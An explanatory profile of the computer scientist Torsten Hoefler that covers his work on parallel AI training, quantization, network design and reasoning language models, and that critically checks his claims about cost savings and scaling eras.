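# Torsten Hoefler on AI compute, scaling and sovereign infrastructure

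## Who is Torsten Hoefler, and how did supercomputing lead him to AI?

Torsten Hoefler is a computer scientist and professor at ETH Zurich, where he heads the Scalable Parallel Computing Laboratory (SPCL). He is also chief architect for AI and machine learning at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. He specializes in high-performance computing, which involves getting thousands of processors to work on one problem without spending most of their time waiting for each other. For roughly the last decade, he has applied the field's methods to large AI models. In March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awarded him its Prize in Computing, a $250,000 award for early- and mid-career researchers. ACM (2025) credits him with many core capabilities of modern supercomputers and key parts of the algorithms that spread AI models across them.

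Hoefler studied at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany and received his doctorate in 2008 from Indiana University. Indiana was the home of Open MPI, a free version of the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard that programs on separate processors use to send each other data. He later helped write the standard and chaired its working group on collective operations and topologies, according to *Awards & Prizes*, a page from ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. At the University of Illinois he led performance modelling for Blue Waters, the first supercomputer to sustain a petaflop, or a million billion operations a second. He moved to ETH Zurich in 2012, and CSCS appointed him chief architect for machine learning in 2023. He had already spent years connecting the centre with scientists in fields such as physics and climate research, according to insideHPC's *ETH Prof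 Torsten Hoefler Joins CSCS as Chief Architect for Machine Learning* (2023).

ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis, said that Hoefler introduced many of his innovations while still a student and that they "remain the definitive way to program massively parallel systems today". In an interview with Russo (2025) for CSCS, Hoefler described the prize-winning work as many pieces, most of them done with others, which sped up AI training by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

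### Why one processor is not enough

A language model starts training as a large set of arbitrary numbers, its parameters. The training program feeds it text in tokens (pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and computes an error. It then works backwards through the model's layers to find the gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how much the error would change with a slight change in that parameter alone. The program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, then takes the next batch of text.

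A common estimate of the arithmetic this takes, for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the processor multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because each layer needs two gradients, one for its own parameters and one for its input, which the layer before it then uses (Ben-Nun and Hoefler, 2018, *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning*).

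Hoefler often uses Google's PaLM as an example. This 2022 model has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens. (The slides in Hoefler (2025), *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models*, give 1.4 trillion tokens, which appears to be a slip.) The rule gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for this training. An accelerator, a chip that does many simple calculations at once, would take 80 years to do them at a steady 10¹⁵ operations a second.

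Memory is an even tighter limit than training time. At two bytes each, PaLM's parameters fill 1.08 terabytes, while a high-end accelerator of that time held 80 gigabytes. Fourteen accelerators could barely store the parameters, with no room for the gradients or for the two running averages per parameter that Adam, a popular training method, keeps. So the work has to be split across many chips, which then have to exchange results. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule does not count that exchange, which supercomputing specialists had studied for decades.

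### Summing gradients across four processors

Suppose four processors, A to D, each hold a copy of the same model and process different text. For one parameter, they compute the gradients 2, 6, 1 and 3. Before updating the model, they add up these gradients and share the total, 12, in an operation that MPI programmers call an allreduce. Each processor then divides the total by four to get the average, 3. An allreduce is a collective operation, which means a communication step that all the processors take part in.

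One way to do it takes two rounds. First, A and B swap numbers and add them, so both hold 8, while C and D do the same and both hold 4. Then A repeats this with C, and B with D, so all four hold 12. With 1,024 processors, the same pattern needs only ten rounds, because each round doubles the number of gradients in every partial sum.

A real model has billions of gradients, however, and in this "butterfly" pattern every processor sends its whole table of them in every round. Another method, named after Rolf Rabenseifner, avoids that. Each of the four processors takes charge of one quarter of the table, collects and adds everyone's numbers for that quarter, and then shares the finished quarter with the rest. Ben-Nun and Hoefler give the running times as

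butterfly: log₂P × (L + S × G)

Rabenseifner: 2 × log₂P × L + 2 × S × G × (P − 1)/P

where P is the number of processors, L the delay of a single message, S the size of the table in bytes and G the time to send one byte. For small tables the delay L dominates and the butterfly wins. For large ones it loses badly. Take 1,024 processors, a model of 8 billion parameters with two-byte gradients (16 gigabytes) and links that carry 50 gigabytes a second. The butterfly moves the table ten times over and takes about 3.2 seconds per update. Rabenseifner's method moves it just under twice, in 0.64 seconds. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, so the choice of algorithm can decide whether the extra processors were worth buying.

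Hoefler and others brought nonblocking collective operations into the third version of the MPI standard. In an ordinary collective operation, the processors stop until the sum is complete, whereas the nonblocking version lets a program start the sum, carry on calculating and collect the result later. This suits neural networks well because the backward pass finishes the last layer's gradients first, so the machines can add those up while they compute the gradients of earlier layers.

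Hoefler told ACM (2024) that the communication libraries of today's AI systems, such as Nvidia's NCCL, are "essentially mini-MPI libraries" that keep the parts of MPI they need. He has a stake in MPI, and the survey that supports his claim is also his own work, written with Ben-Nun. In the papers they reviewed, MPI was the usual way for deep-learning researchers to connect several machines from 2016 on, and they describe the main allreduce algorithms as ones that the field had "rediscovered". Hoefler's 2025 slides describe Bill Gropp's work with a colleague on collectives in the MPI Forum as central, and he does not present himself as the founder of this line of work.

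### Three ways to divide a model

Copying the whole model to every processor is one way to divide the work, but it is impossible for a model like PaLM. The alternatives are easiest to see in a small example, where four processors train a four-layer network on a batch of eight text samples. Each layer is a table of 1,000 × 1,000 parameters, so the network has 4 million parameters in total.

Under data parallelism, every processor holds all 4 million parameters and handles two samples. The processors work independently until the end of the batch, when they use an allreduce to sum the gradients for all 4 million parameters. The scheme is simple, but it saves no memory, and the batch size limits how many processors it can use. Ben-Nun and Hoefler report that increasing the batch size eventually harms the quality of the trained model, although by 2018 researchers had raised the workable limit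 from thousands of samples to 64,000.

Pipeline parallelism gives each processor one layer, or 1 million parameters. The first processor finishes a sample, passes 1,000 numbers to the second and starts on the next sample. This needs far less communication, but the last processor is idle until the first sample reaches it. Eight samples take 11 steps to pass through four layers, and each processor is busy for 8 of them, or 73% of the time.

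Operator parallelism (also called "tensor" parallelism, and "model parallelism" in the survey) splits each layer across the processors. Each processor holds a quarter of each table and computes 250 of the layer's 1,000 outputs for all eight samples. No processor idles at the start, and the memory per processor again falls to 1 million parameters. But the processors must exchange partial results after every layer before any of them can continue, so the method is only worthwhile over very fast links.

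The three schemes fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. With eight processors, one could keep two copies of the toy network, divide each copy into two stages of two layers, and split every layer between two processors. Each processor then holds 1 million parameters and has only three partners: one that shares its layers, one in the neighbouring stage, and one in the other copy, with which it sums gradients. The survey includes measurements for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. On four accelerators, data or operator parallelism alone made training at best about 2.2 times as fast as on one. Using data parallelism for some layers and operator parallelism for others made it 3.1 times as fast.

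DistBelief, an earlier Google system described in Ben-Nun and Hoefler's survey, had already combined all three schemes. After going through 240 papers, Ben-Nun and Hoefler added a common way to analyse the schemes. They describe any calculation by its work (the total number of operations) and its depth (the longest chain of operations that have to wait for one another). Adding 1,024 numbers always takes 1,023 additions, but the depth is 1,023 if one adds them in a row and only 10 if one adds them in pairs. Dividing work by depth gives a suitable number of processors for the job, which is about 100 when adding in pairs. Applying this method to neural networks, they found that a layer's work grows in proportion to its size, while its depth grows at most with the logarithm of its size. Larger networks can therefore use more processors, as long as communication between the processors is fast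 enough.

The combination got its now common name later. Hoefler told ACM that "Within Microsoft we first coined the term '3D parallelism' based on this work", and that it quickly caught on. This is his recollection; the survey uses the term "hybrid parallelism". He also said that the three directions of communication led to the insight that the traffic forms a three-dimensional grid with its ends joined, which became the basis of one of his network designs.

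### Microsoft and the Maia chip

Hoefler has worked for Microsoft alongside his academic posts, reportedly since 2017. ACM calls him a long-term consultant to the company on large-scale AI and networking. He has also contributed to Maia, Microsoft's programme to develop its own AI accelerators. *Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026) lists him among its seventeen authors, all under Microsoft's name. He therefore speaks about the cost of AI computing both as an adviser to one of its largest buyers and as a public-sector architect.

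In January 2026, Microsoft launched Maia 200, a chip for inference (running finished models) that can be used in clusters of up to 6,144 (Microsoft, 2026). Its design is based on the idea that moving data is harder than calculating with it. On a classical GPU, the same kind of program thread both fetches data and computes. On Maia 200, small control processors queue instructions for separate units, some of which only move data while others only calculate. Each instruction includes the conditions that must be met before it runs. A programmer can therefore have the next block of data arrive while the chip is still processing the last one, much as a nonblocking collective overlaps communication between machines with computation.

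This only works if it is clear in advance which data the chip will need. Xu and colleagues argue that it is for most AI work, because the sequence of operations hardly depends on the text. They acknowledge exceptions, mainly "mixture of experts" models, where each token determines which parts of the model run. They report savings of 30% in cost and 15% in energy compared with any other accelerator in Microsoft's fleet, but the data are internal, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

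### "Performance as a Science"

Hoefler has long been concerned with claims of that sort. His laboratory's motto is "Performance as a Science", by which he means using mathematical models to predict how fast a program can run on a machine, and measuring its speed as carefully as an experimental scientist would. Hoefler and Belli (2015), in *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, examined 120 papers from three leading conferences, found that readers often could not tell whether a reported improvement was real or due to chance, and proposed twelve rules for benchmarking.

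The first concerns speedup, the most popular number in the field. Authors should state what they compare against and how many seconds that base case took. If a parallel program needs 100 seconds on one processor and 2.5 seconds on 64, its authors can truthfully report a speedup of 40. However, the program carries overheads that are useless on a single processor. If the best ordinary program for the same task takes 20 seconds, the user gains a factor of 8. The factor of 10 to 1,000 that Hoefler gave Russo has no stated base case, so by his own standard it is only a rough indication.

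Another of Hoefler and Belli's rules is to use the harmonic mean when averaging rates. If a machine performs one task of 600 operations at 100 operations a second and another of the same size at 10, the tasks take 6 and 60 seconds. That makes 1,200 operations in 66 seconds, or about 18 a second. The harmonic mean of the two rates gives exactly this figure, while the ordinary mean gives 55.

*Benchmarking data science* (Hoefler, 2022) later applied the argument to data science in a humorous list of twelve fallacies, each with a remedy. Deep500, benchmarking software that Ben-Nun, Hoefler and colleagues published in 2019, applies it to deep learning, measuring accuracy together with speed, from single operations up to training on many machines.

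Under a further rule, authors should show the best possible performance so that readers can see how close a result comes to it. Hoefler's recent work on AI networks takes this approach. In November 2026 he, Tommaso Bonato and six colleagues presented a study, with an abstract in *Publications of Torsten Hoefler*, based on recordings of real training and inference runs. They calculated the shortest time each run could take on networks of different speeds, for systems of up to 4,096 accelerators. They checked the model against real hardware only at the sizes where this was feasible. The benefit of a faster network varies greatly between workloads. It is clear in some ranges, but in others a buyer would pay for bandwidth that makes almost no difference.

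## How does his research make large models cheaper to train and run?

Hoefler's work on the cost of AI is based on the premise that moving data costs more than calculating with it. In his slides for a talk in Paris, *From Big Large Language Models to Fast Reasoning Language Models*, Hoefler (2025) wrote "Moving Data is Most Expensive!" and promised to show how to reduce cost by a factor of 1,000.

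Nvidia's A100, a typical accelerator released in 2020, can do about 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only about 2 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To run at full speed, it has to do about 150 operations for every byte it reads. Multiplying two large tables of numbers easily reaches that ratio, because each number is used in thousands of multiplications. Adding two lists falls far short of it, because for every addition the chip reads two numbers and writes one, moving six bytes for a single operation.

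### Fewer trips to memory

In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They timed the training of one BERT layer in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the runtime. The other 39% went to operations such as rescaling and adding lists of numbers, which involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data.

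Removing all of this other work and keeping only the matrix multiplications would make the layer run about 1.6 times as fast (1/0.61). To get part of that speedup, Ivanov and colleagues used DaCe, a programming framework that represents a program as a graph, with an edge for every movement of data. The graph shows where a program writes a result to memory and then reads it back in the next step. For example, if three successive steps each read and write a list of a million numbers, they move six million numbers in and out of memory. Combining them into a single "fused" step reduces that to two million.

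The order in which numbers are stored in memory also affects speed. One fused operation took 65 microseconds with its best settings and 771 with others that had seemed just as sensible. The best layout for one operation can be bad for the next, so the team measured every feasible layout and searched for the sequence that would run the whole layer fastest.

The result was 23% less data movement and a layer that trained 1.30 times as fast as in PyTorch. BERT as a whole trained 1.19 times as fast, and one layer trained only 1.08 times as fast as in DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that engineers had tuned by hand for this model. Ivanov and colleagues also estimated that their method could save $3.6 million of the $12 million it cost to train GPT-3, a figure that Hoefler repeated in Paris. That is 30% of the cost, but a program that runs 1.30 times as fast takes only 23% less time, which would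 save about $2.8 million. The speedup for the whole of BERT would save about $1.9 million. Hoefler said in Paris that these ideas are now in production, but he didn't name any products.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Generating text for a single user is an extreme case of the same problem. The chip must read all the model's parameters for every new token, but it uses each one in only one multiplication and one addition. At two bytes per parameter, that is one operation per byte, while an A100 needs 150 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The chip spends nearly all its time reading, so storing the parameters with fewer bits (quantization) speeds up generation even if the arithmetic stays the same.

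The obvious way to do this is to round every parameter to the nearest permitted value. With 3 bits there are only eight such values, however, and the errors ruin the model. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, a paper with Hoefler as third of four authors, aimed to preserve what each layer computes instead. For a layer with parameters W and sample inputs X, they look for rounded parameters Ŵ that minimize

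‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the total squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. GPTQ rounds one column of W at a time and then adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to make up for the error.

Take a layer that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both parameters are 0.4 and only whole numbers are allowed. Ordinary rounding turns both into 0. If both inputs are 1, the output falls from 0.8 to 0. GPTQ rounds the first parameter to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The output is now 1, so the error is 0.2 instead of 0.8. This works because the two inputs rise and fall together. In general, the correction to w₂ is

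(w₁ − ŵ₁) × Σx₁x₂ / Σx₂²

where the sums run over the sample inputs. If the inputs are unrelated, the first sum is zero and the second parameter cannot help. For thousands of parameters, GPTQ takes the corrections from the inverse of a large table of such sums, the Hessian.

An earlier method also compensated for errors, but it chose a separate rounding order for every row and took an hour on a network of 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that one fixed order for all rows works almost as well in large layers and lets the rows share a single table. With this and other changes, they quantized a model of 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one A100.

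A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 66 at 3 bits. (Frantar and colleagues give 326 and 63, mainly because they count in multiples of 1,024.) The 3-bit version fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator instead of five, and it generated text 3.25 times as fast on an A100 and 4.5 times as fast on the cheaper A6000. These speedups were measured with one request at a time. A server that processes many requests together reuses each parameter it reads, so reading fewer bytes speeds it up less.

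GPTQ lost little accuracy in the largest models. On the openly available OPT-175B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 8.34 to 8.68 at 3 bits, whereas ordinary rounding raised it to about 7,300. But in the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, GPTQ nearly doubled perplexity, from 27.65 to 53.85. Frantar and colleagues also called for a thorough study of how compression affects bias, which their accuracy tests did not cover.

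Several methods built on this work. *SpQR* (2023) stores the parameters most sensitive to rounding separately, aiming to stay within 1% of the 16-bit model's perplexity. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) traces this step to GPTQ's error calculation. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotate the values inside a model to remove extreme ones without changing the output, so that both parameters and intermediate results fit in 4 bits. *SliceGPT* (2024) shrinks the parameter tables by deleting whole rows and columns. According to *DFRot* (2024), others have since improved on QuaRot by training the rotations. GPTQ was still a standard of comparison in *G²PTQ* (2026).

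### Leaving parameters out, and the case for new chips

One can also remove parameters altogether. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey by Hoefler and four colleagues, concludes that networks with many connections removed can perform as well as the originals or better. In Paris, Hoefler spoke of models with 95% of their parameters removed that had "essentially same quality" and were up to 20 times cheaper.

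Removing 95% of a model's parameters shrinks it by less than a factor of 20, because a sparse model also has to record where the remaining parameters belong. A table of a million 16-bit parameters takes up 2 megabytes, and the 50,000 remaining parameters need 100 kilobytes. If the program stores the distance from each to the next in one byte, that adds 50 kilobytes, and the table shrinks by a factor of about 13. Making the model faster is harder, because accelerators work best on regular blocks of numbers. In his slides, Hoefler warns that the pattern of the gaps matters at least as much as their number, and that low levels of sparsity are "not (really) worth it".

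These limits are part of his case for specialized hardware. GPTQ did not reduce the arithmetic, because mainstream accelerators in 2022 could not multiply a 16-bit number by a 4-bit one and had to convert the parameters back first. A chip with low-precision arithmetic could reduce the work of calculating as well as of reading the parameters, if methods like QuaRot also shrink the other number in each multiplication. Hoefler lists three principles for cheaper computing: datatypes, sparsity and "spatial" designs, which spread a calculation across a chip so data can flow from one unit to the next.

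He also draws a comparison with the brain, where neurons in the hippocampus can reliably distinguish about 24 signal strengths, or 4.6 bits. "Why are we computing with FP32?" he asks, meaning 32-bit numbers. The comparison is suggestive at best, because brains and neural networks learn by different methods. The GPTQ measurements are much better evidence, though they concern models that had already been trained. Training adds up many tiny changes, which coarse rounding can wipe out, and Hoefler gives the training method as one technical reason for the higher precision.

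### Filling the gaps in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism leaves processors idle at the start and end of each batch, and training makes this worse than in the forward-only example above. Each batch has to travel through the layers and back again, and the backward pass takes about twice as long. With four processors and a batch in four parts, an ordinary pipeline needs 21 units of time, where one unit is the forward pass of one part through one processor. Each processor has only 12 units of work, so it is idle for 43% of the time. In general, the idle share is

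(D − 1) / (N + D − 1)

for D processors and N parts.

*Chimera* (Li and Hoefler, 2021) runs two pipelines through the same processors in opposite directions. The first processor holds the first layers of one copy of the model and the last layers of another, and the last processor holds the reverse. Half of the batch enters at each end, so the last processor can start immediately. In the example, the batch now takes 16 units and the idle share falls to 25%.

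Chimera's drawback is that every processor stores two sets of layers, and the processors have to sum the gradients from the two copies of each layer. It does much of this summing during the remaining idle time, using nonblocking collective operations. Chimera also spreads the memory for intermediate results more evenly than an ordinary pipeline, where the first processor may have to keep four sets of results while the last keeps one.

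Li and Hoefler tested Chimera on up to 2,048 nodes of Piz Daint, a CSCS supercomputer with one accelerator per node. On a version of GPT-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, it was 1.38 to 2.34 times as fast as other methods that keep all processors in step, and 1.16 to 2.01 times as fast as methods that avoid waiting by calculating with slightly outdated parameters, at some risk to accuracy. The advantage can shrink when the batch is large, because the idle time at the start and end is then a smaller share of the total. With large batches, the average gain for a BERT model on 32 nodes was only 6% over the best other method that keeps processors in step.

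Hoefler's group has also looked for savings in the other traffic of a training run. In *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (2018), Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues proved that training still converges if processors exchange only their largest gradients and carry the rest over to later rounds. According to Hoefler's slides, processors can hold back 90% to 99.9% of the values. NoPFS, the software in *Clairvoyant Prefetching for Distributed Machine Learning I/O* (2021), fetches each training sample before a machine needs it. It can do this because the samples' "random" order follows from a known starting number.

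### Cheaper networks

By 2022 Hoefler thought that improvements to single chips were approaching their limits and that the next savings had to come from the whole system. Large machines often use a "fat tree", layers of switches with enough capacity for every accelerator to send data to any other at full speed. In *HammingMesh*, Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues (2022) argue that AI training wastes most of this capacity, because under 3D parallelism each accelerator exchanges data with only a few others. They calculate that for 16,384 accelerators in a 32 × 32 × 16 arrangement, traffic between two halves of the machine needs at most 12.5% of the capacity a fat tree provides.

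HammingMesh places accelerators on boards, for example in a 4 × 4 grid, with short, cheap printed connections between neighbours. The boards form a larger grid, where switches connect only boards in the same row or column. Data for a board in a different row and column passes through a board in between. A job can skip broken boards as long as it uses the same columns in each row. A plain torus, a grid with its opposite edges joined, costs slightly less but is much less flexible.

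At April 2022 prices, a fat tree for about 16,000 accelerators would cost $680 million, and a HammingMesh with 4 × 4 boards would cost $43.3 million. Per unit of bandwidth in a large allreduce, the HammingMesh is 14.5 times cheaper. With 2 × 2 boards it is only 2.8 times cheaper, so the "10-15x" on Hoefler's slides is the top of the range. The comparison includes the boards and the accelerators' forwarding hardware in the accelerators' price, which favours HammingMesh. The performance figures come from simulations.

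Some models train more slowly on the cheaper network, HammingMesh. A training step of ResNet-152, an image-recognition model, takes practically as long as on a fat tree, but a step of GPT-3 takes 49.9 milliseconds instead of 34.8. In the smaller of the study's two clusters, which has about 1,000 accelerators, a fat tree costs $24,700 per accelerator and a HammingMesh costs $2,600. Because the accelerators still cost money during the extra time, the saving outweighs the slowdown for GPT-3 only if the rest of the system costs less than about $48,000 per accelerator.

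Ultra Ethernet specifies how data travels over a network, whatever its layout. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes its purpose as giving very large AI and scientific systems fast, reliable communication while drawing on the huge market for Ethernet equipment. InfiniBand, the last major standard of this kind, is more than two decades old. Ultra Ethernet can spread the packets of one message over many routes, accept them in any order, and tolerate networks that lose packets. The protocol is designed so that hardware can handle all of it.

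The network study mentioned earlier, *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026), shows how much bandwidth is worth buying for particular models. It found that Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, would train almost as fast on 4,096 accelerators with much less bandwidth between machines. But for Llama 70B on 128 accelerators, going from 100 to 200 gigabits a second roughly halves the training time, and training at 20 gigabits a second would take nearly 30 times as long as at 200. Even then, going from 800 to 1,600 gigabits a second almost doubles the cost of the network for a small gain.

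The model behind these figures assumes a network without congestion and accelerators of fixed speed. Faster chips would finish their calculations sooner and spend a larger share of their time waiting for data, so bandwidth that is surplus today could become a bottleneck. The figures also leave the much faster links within a machine unchanged, so they fit the thinking behind HammingMesh, which is to buy plenty of bandwidth between neighbours and less across the whole system. The benefit of a faster network also depends on how the work is divided. In *TRANSIT* (2026), cutting one job from 16 accelerators to 8, with ordinary processor memory holding what no longer fit, reduced the benefit of a fourfold faster network from 2.4 times to 1.5.

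### Is it a factor of 1,000?

In Paris, Hoefler summed up these methods as a cost and performance improvement of more than 1,000 times. He did not show the calculation, but he credited compression with a factor of 100 and HammingMesh with 10 to 15, which multiply to at least 1,000. The published gains apply to different things:

| Method | Gain | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Better data movement | 1.19× for BERT | Accelerator time in training |
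| Chimera | 1.16× to 2.34× | Accelerator time in training |
| Quantization to 3 bits | 5.3× from 16 bits | Memory for a finished model |
| Sparsity | Up to 20× | Parameters to store and use |
| HammingMesh | 2.8× to 14.5× | Price of network bandwidth |

The network factor is the clearest example of one that can't simply be multiplied with the rest, because it applies to only part of the cost. Bonato and colleagues put the network at roughly 20% of the cost of training a frontier model. If the network becomes 14.5 times cheaper, the total bill falls by 19%, a factor of 1.23. Multiplying this by 1.19 for better data movement and 1.38 for Chimera's gain over the best rival method that keeps processors in step gives a factor of about 2 for training. Even this assumes that gains found on one model carry over to others and that the cheaper network doesn't slow anything down.

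GPTQ and SpQR compress models after training, so they don't reduce the cost of training. They make inference cheaper, and some of those savings multiply. With GPTQ, a model ran on one A100 instead of five and was 3.25 times as fast, which cut the accelerator time per token by a factor of about 16. The saving would probably be smaller on a busy server, because a model spread over five accelerators leaves most of them idle when it has only one request to process.

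The savings from different compression methods also overlap. Hoefler's tenfold gain from quantization is about right for going from 32 bits to 3, but the models in the GPTQ paper started at 16. After quantization, sparsity has less left to save. In the table of a million parameters, storing those that remain in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks them to 25 kilobytes, but their positions still take up 50. The table ends up 27 times smaller than at the start, whereas multiplying the fourfold cut in bits by the twentyfold cut in parameters would suggest 80.

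## Where does he think AI scaling is heading, and what risks does he see?

In 2025 Hoefler gave versions of a talk, "Three Eras in The Age of Computation", in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Providence. The talk divides the recent history of language models by what their developers increased: first the size of the models, then the amount of training data, and now the computation models use for reasoning.

### Three eras

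The first era runs from the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, to ChatGPT in 2022. Developers mainly added parameters. BERT's larger version had 340 million in 2018, GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020 and PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. Developers had reason to continue because, under scaling laws, a model's error fell predictably as its size, data and training compute grew. But larger models cost more to run, and Hoefler asks in his slides, "How to turn this into a business serving millions of customers?"

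In the second era, developers responded by training smaller models on more and better data. Hoefler's example is Meta's LLaMA, released in 2023. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.4 for PaLM. Meta found the two models competitive, although LLaMA uses only about an eighth of the arithmetic per token. Hoefler writes that this approach "needs even more (pre)training compute", meaning compute for the main round of training on text. That is true for a model of a given size, but the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations for LLaMA, a fifth of PaLM's total, so the second era could reduce training compute as well as inference compute.

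By Hoefler's figures, the price of a million tokens fell from $120 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 with its successor, GPT-4o, in December 2024.

Hoefler says the second era ended because language models were "a great knowledge base but bad at reasoning" and because the supply of text was limited. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that pre-training would end because "we have but one internet".

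The third era began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Hoefler lists its price as $60 per million tokens, six times that of GPT-4o. The difference per answer is larger because a reasoning model also writes out its steps. If it writes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs 60 times as much. He says o1's successor, o3, costs more than $5,000 per task, but doesn't name the task.

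In the talk's slides, Hoefler presents all this as a path "From LLMs to AHI", or Artificial Human Intelligence. He does not define the term there, and in Providence he put a question mark after it. He shows o3 scoring 87% on a science test and adds "We are NOT done yet!" People with doctorates score 81% on the test in their own field and 34% outside it.

### Learning without new human text

"Fact is that we will soon run out of data to train LLMs with," Hoefler told Russo in March 2025. Developers would then have to rely on synthetic data, which models produce themselves. He said a model must learn with little or no human supervision for this data to teach it to reason.

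Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that, if trends continued, developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The leading laboratories rarely publish how many tokens they use, so it is hard to say how close they are to running out.

Synthetic data also cannot help much unless some step separates the model's good output from its bad. In the abstract of his Providence talk, Hoefler describes his version as "constructive hallucination", in which the model invents new hypotheses and then tests them through chains of reasoning.

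How well this works depends on the checker. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and the checker accepts all the true ones but also a tenth of the false ones. It accepts 190, of which 90 (47%) are false, and training on all 190 would teach the model many errors. If the checker accepts only one in a thousand of the false hypotheses, less than 1% of the accepted set is false. An ordinary program can check a sorted list or a proof of a theorem that reliably. A chain of reasoning written by the same model is a much weaker check, since it may contain the same mistake as the hypothesis.

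### Searching for the next step

Hoefler explains reasoning models by comparing them to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero used a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to judge the resulting positions. Before each move, it expanded up to 1,600 positions in a tree of possible continuations. In a reasoning model of this type, the moves are steps in an argument. One language model, the policy model, proposes the steps. A second, the value model, has its output layer replaced so that it returns a score instead of text. It learns how to score by training on problems with known answers, such as mathematics exercises.

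His example is sorting the list 3, 2, 4, 5, 7, 12, 5, 6. The policy model proposes several first steps, including "Numbers are blue", "Look up Quicksort" and "Split into two balanced sets". "Numbers are blue" is useless and scores 0.001. Further down the tree, the model can divide the list into "3, 2, 4, 5" and "7, 12, 5, 6", which scores 0.12, or into "3, 4" and "5, 2", which loses half the numbers and scores 0.01.

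The program can't simply follow the best first score, because a promising step may lead nowhere. Monte Carlo tree search therefore tries many paths and passes the scores at their ends back up the tree. AlphaGo Zero chose which branch to try next by the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average score found so far beyond a step, P the probability that the policy gave it, n the number of times the search has tried it, and N the number of tries for all the alternatives together. The constant c sets how much the search favours neglected branches.

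In an example with c = 0.2, the search has made nine tries. Eight went to splitting the list (Q = 0.10, P = 0.5) and one to looking up Quicksort (Q = 0.06, P = 0.3). The formula gives 0.133 for splitting and 0.150 for looking up, so the search tries looking up again, even though its Q and P are lower. If that try brings no better score, the values become 0.135 and 0.123, and the search goes back to splitting. At the end, it takes the most promising step from the root and starts again from there.

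Hoefler calls this "Extremely expensive!", with up to thousands of inferences per reasoning step, so he expects spending to shift from training to inference. A dense model uses six operations per parameter for each token it trains on and two for each token it generates, so inference has used as much computation as training once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For PaLM, that is 2.3 trillion tokens, or 4.7 billion answers of 500 tokens. A service that gives a million answers a day would take almost 13 years to generate that much text, but less than five days if a search generated 1,000 times as much text for each answer.

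### Graph of Thoughts and x1

His group had worked on such structures before o1 appeared. Earlier prompting methods had a model write its steps in a chain, or explore several chains as branches of a tree. *Graph of Thoughts* (2023), by Besta, Blach and colleagues with Hoefler as last author, also lets the model merge branches. To sort a long list, its program has the model split the list into shorter ones, sort each several times, keep the best attempts and merge them.

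They counted one error for each neighbouring pair in the wrong order and one for each missing or extra digit. If a model sorts 3, 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, the error is 1 because one digit is missing. Graph of Thoughts improved the quality of sorting by 62% over a tree-based method and cut the cost by more than 31%. The task suited the method, since merging sorted lists is a standard way to sort. People also had to design the plan for each type of task in advance.

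A reasoning language model should find such steps by itself. *Reasoning Language Models: A Blueprint* (2025), by Besta, Barth and colleagues including Hoefler, breaks these systems into interchangeable parts: the shape of the reasoning (chain, tree or graph), the search method, the policy and value models, and the training signal. That signal can reward either the final answer alone or each step. Graph of Thoughts is one of many special cases within this framework.

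The blueprint comes with x1, a software framework for building and testing small reasoning models from these parts. Besta and colleagues mainly offer practical guidance and did not set out to beat o1. They recommend training the policy and value models in phases, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), and using data similar to what the base model was trained on. They hoped to narrow the gap between "rich AI" and "poor AI".

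Two related projects are meant to make answers cheaper or better informed. Knowledge Graph of Thoughts collects facts in a graph so that a small model can handle harder tasks, and Multi-Head RAG retrieves documents that cover several aspects of a question.

### Which expectations came true?

Hoefler was right that reasoning would drive the next advances. He also hoped to turn reasoning models into scientific collaborators, according to the podcast summary *Torsten Hoefler* (ACM ByteCast, September 2025). Models have come closest to this in mathematics, where a proof checker can test what they propose.

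Inference has also grown. Models now often work as agents, which can take many steps and write many more tokens to finish one task. This growth alone does not show how companies divide their spending between training and inference.

His forecast about supervision has held up best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero using such checks, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

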